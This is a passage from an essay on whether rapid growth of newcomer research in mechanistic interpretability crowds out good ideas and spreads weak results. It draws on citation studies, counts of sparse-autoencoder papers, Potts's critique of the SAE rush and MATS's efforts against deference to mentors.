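Even correct papers can draw attention away from one another. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, proposed two ways this might happen. Overloaded readers may judge new work mainly by how it relates to papers they already know, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. And when too many new ideas arrive at once, competition for attention may keep any of them from being noticed for long enough to gain a following.

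Chu and Evans analyzed 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that larger fields concentrate attention on established work. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. The share of citations going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

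The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of papers that researchers cite more often in place of older work than alongside it falls from 49% to 13%.

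Interpretability is much smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. In a search of *Web of Science*, a large journal index, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 papers on mechanistic interpretability from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 in three publication venues in 2025. Both counts miss forum posts, but the field would still have been far smaller with those included. Chu and Evans didn't test small subfields, and they couldn't rule out other causes, though field size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time. Their results are a warning about where continued growth might lead, but only weak evidence that newcomers had crowded interpretability by 2024.

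But the possible loss is large. If 500 projects hid one method worth 5,000 researcher-weeks, the loss would be ten weeks per project. In the invented examples above, reading time and false leads together came to only about 1.3 weeks. Crowding could therefore matter more than both, even if it rarely hides anything important.

Weak results may hurt newcomers' own work the most. Chu and Evans found that successful papers in the largest fields usually become famous almost immediately, while those in small fields typically take years. An unknown author with an unusual idea depends on being discovered gradually, whereas a large laboratory can attract readers on the day it publishes.

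### After a hit

A hit changes what people work on next. If it draws newcomers into near-identical follow-ups, the field explores fewer ideas even as the number of projects grows. Many attempts at one idea are less likely to produce a hit than the same number spread over several, as in the earlier example of correlated projects.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) has the best available count of SAE research. It reviews 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to early October. The researchers caution that these yearly counts don't measure the field's growth, because they concentrated their search on 2024 onwards and dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published in 2025 counts as 2025.

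Their categories give a rough idea of how varied the follow-ups were. Of the 138 studies, 61 (44%) are mainly about the method itself, with 28 on designing the dictionary and 33 on how to study its features. Many of the designs differ mainly in the rule for which features are active, such as keeping a fixed number or learning a threshold for each one. But the method has also spread to new subjects. Eleven of the studies from 2026 are mainly about speech, images or other non-text data, compared with one from 2025. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the studies are near-duplicates.

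Potts gives a harsher account. He writes that from about May 2024 to March 2025 people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, and that he often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable. In August 2024 he had publicly called this convergence premature, because SAEs had no record of experimental success that would justify neglecting everything else. Potts develops rival methods and helped create *AxBench*, so he is not neutral. But his account is consistent with a note Nanda wrote in July 2024, which steered beginners away from Nanda's own list of 200 problems partly because the list left out SAEs.

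According to Potts, the rush began with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one SAE feature so that its model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. He also writes that negative results had little influence until well-known SAE researchers started to report them, and that opinion then turned too far against SAEs. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga also calls the later dismissal of SAEs "an overcorrection".

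If a laboratory's demonstration started the rush, newcomer projects are only partly to blame for it. Supporters should hold newcomers responsible for about the same share of the rush's harm as they credit them with of the value of SAEs. If they claim a tenth of the value for newcomers, they should accept about a tenth of the harm.

Some crowding after a hit is also sensible. A successful method is evidence that an area is productive, so the first follow-ups have a better chance than a project chosen at random. Crowding becomes a problem when the obvious extensions are done and people keep arriving because the subject is popular. Potts thinks shared benchmarks would help unknown groups with good results get noticed. His group made *AxBench* in a few months with very little money.

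### Labels, failures and corrections

Supporters can reply that forum posts usually make clear how tentative they are, and such labels probably do reduce false leads. But readers tend to remember a striking number better than the warning attached to it. Many took the interim report's most dramatic estimate too seriously, even though the report was clearly labelled as tentative.

Published failures can save other people time. If a post about a failed idea takes its readers 25 hours in total, and repeating the idea would take someone four weeks, or 160 hours, publication saves time overall when it prevents about one repetition for every six posts. With fewer readers per post, it would need to prevent even fewer repetitions.

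In the earlier calculation, negative results are more reliable than positive ones. Only 20 of the 740 claims that fail the test are true, so the test is right about 97% of the failures, compared with 31% of the passes. But 90% of the claims were false to begin with, so a failure raises a reader's confidence that a claim is false only from 90% to 97%. A beginner's negative result may be even less informative, because a coding mistake might be the only reason the idea failed. The most useful negative results are about ideas that many people would otherwise try, and include enough detail to show that the author tested the idea properly.

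This makes it hard to reduce noise by publishing less. Chu and Evans suggest rewarding researchers for fewer, deeper and more original papers. A programme could therefore ask scholars to write up only their strongest results, but other people would then repeat the failures. A searchable list with a short entry for each failed project might keep most of the benefit of full write-ups and take much less time to read.

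Newcomers also wrote some of the corrections. Makelov and Lange listed SERI MATS as their affiliation on the patching paper, and an earlier version of the argument had appeared on LessWrong. MATS also supported the sparse-probing study. If either paper stopped a few research groups from relying on a bad test, it could have saved more time than dozens of weak posts wasted. But Nanda co-wrote both papers, so they are better evidence for supervised newcomer projects than for unsupervised ones.

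### The charge that growth dilutes the field's judgement

Critics of rapid growth also worried that if a field takes in many naive people, or people who simply adopt their mentors' views, its members may become worse at judging which research is good. Counting mistaken papers would not reveal this problem. MATS responded to this criticism in its May 2023 post.

MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", that is, to learn how their mentors think without taking their conclusions on trust. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a research plan with deadlines that named the danger the project was meant to reduce and explained how it would help. MATS invited seminar speakers with opposing views and mixed scholars from different research streams in housing and discussion groups. It also pointed out that scholars spent far more time with one another than with their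 mentors.

These are reasonable precautions against deferring to a mentor. It is less clear that they protect against fashion, because scholars who spend most of their time with their peers can pick up the same enthusiasms from them. The research plan should have helped more, since a scholar who has to explain how a project reduces a particular danger can't justify it only by the popularity of SAEs. MATS offered no data on whether these measures worked, and its rules did not apply to hackathon teams or people posting on their own.

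MATS partly accepted the criticism in a reply to a comment. It said it had been trying since summer 2022 to have as many people working on AI safety in parallel as was prudent, given the available mentors and talent. It added that slower, more careful research would seem wise if advanced AI were further away, because rapid growth carries the risks its critics had described. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has more reason to accept a lot of weak work to get results sooner than someone who expects it in several decades.

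### What a measurement would need

There seem to be no published figures on how often newcomers' interpretability results turn out to be wrong, or on whether they are wrong more often than other people's. Without these figures, nobody can say how much of the noise newcomers caused. As a start, a fairly small study could take 100 newcomer posts and 100 posts by experienced researchers from the same months, repeat each main experiment with a randomised network for comparison, and count the later projects that relied on results that failed.

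Crowding would be harder to measure, because the study would have to find good work that people overlooked. It could look among ideas that somebody later had to rediscover. Potts points out that a 2017 method called SPINE used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in word vectors five years before the interim report, and he thinks such early work deserves much more credit. The newcomers of 2022 to 2024 can't have crowded it out, since they had not yet arrived.
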